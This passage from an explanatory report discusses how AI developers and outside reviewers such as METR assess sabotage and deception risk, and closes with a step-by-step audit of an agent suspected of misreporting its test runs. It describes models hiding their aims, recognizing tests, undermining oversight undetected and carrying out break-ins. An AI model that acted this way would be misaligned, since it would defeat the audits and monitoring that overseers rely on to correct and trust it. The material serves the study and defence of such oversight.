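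Anthropic also disclosed a weakness in this evidence. Its training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its reasoning, a practice Anthropic had moved away from with newer models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) adds that an internal team and METR both agreed that the risk was very low but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

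One of the three claims soon stopped being useful. By April 2026, Anthropic was describing Mythos Preview as highly capable at many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days. Developers therefore can't apply an old assessment to a new model without checking which parts still hold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 made it a separate claim that models could not undermine the alignment assessment. In April, Anthropic divided its case into two parts. The first concerns whether a model would attempt serious harm, and draws on audits, monitoring of training, trial use inside the company and experience with earlier models. The second concerns whether monitoring and security would stop an attempt. This second part is valuable because those safeguards can reduce the danger even when nobody can settle whether the model has a hidden aim.

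Anthropic's sources of evidence share an important assumption, although it describes them as "often independent". The first of the August report's eight main claims is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without detection. Mowshowitz points out that, by Anthropic's own account, many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. A model that could hide its aims might pass the audit, behave well in trial use and leave nothing suspicious in its training record. The report lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

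Mowshowitz also questions whether Anthropic would notice a serious problem. The company discovered its models' break-ins only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. This is strong evidence against assuming that routine monitoring works, although Anthropic has since expanded it. In September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low rather than very low, because the incidents had made it less certain.

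#### What outside reviewers can check

METR's reviews should provide evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's judgment, but METR's access has varied. Anthropic supplied unredacted drafts and other material for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It shared an unredacted report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6. METR found the evidence in that report generally clear but thought more analysis would improve it in places.

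By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review but did neither. Reviewers who see only a developer's report can check whether its argument is coherent and compare its claims with public information. They need the transcripts and other records behind the report to check whether those claims match what happened.

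Giving auditors more access doesn't ensure that the evidence is clear or that readers can check it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had occurred, but readers have to trust METR about evidence they can't see. Although the assessment concerns how much AI speeds up research, not whether models deceive, outside audits of deception could face the same difficulties.

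Comparing companies can also help. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If one company's monitoring repeatedly catches a problem that another company never reports, reviewers have reason to ask whether the second company's models are better or its monitoring is worse.

### A sensible order of work

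An auditor who investigates the agent that repaired the payment software has to deal with both of its claims. Checking what it did is usually easier than checking what it might do, and the results can guide later questions. A reasonable order would be:

1. **Prepare before the agent starts.** The company blocks actions it could not reverse and stores the logs where the agent can't edit them.
2. **State what each explanation predicts.** If the agent ran the tests honestly, the log should contain the command and the original tests should pass again. The auditor also lists innocent reasons for a mismatch, such as a fault in the logging software.
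3. **Check the agent's actions.** The auditor examines the log and file changes, then repeats the tests on a clean copy. If there are too many records to read, an AI reviewer can screen them. The auditor plants some known cases to measure how many the reviewer misses, and reads a sample of the records it clears.
4. **Question copies of the agent before revealing the evidence.** The auditor asks which files it changed and which tests it ran, then compares the answers with the records and with those of a similar model that has nothing to hide.
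5. **Test for particular hidden aims.** The auditor reruns the agent with different users, incentives and signs of being in a test. Probe readings can suggest where to look further.
6. **Look for a shared weakness.** The auditor asks whether a single ability, such as recognizing tests, could have defeated every check. An outside reviewer with access to the original records then repeats the most important ones.

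If a hidden aim is still plausible after all this, the company can set the agent's access according to how much harm the agent could do with it. It might require a person to approve the agent's proposed changes to the payment software but let it correct spelling on the company's website without approval.
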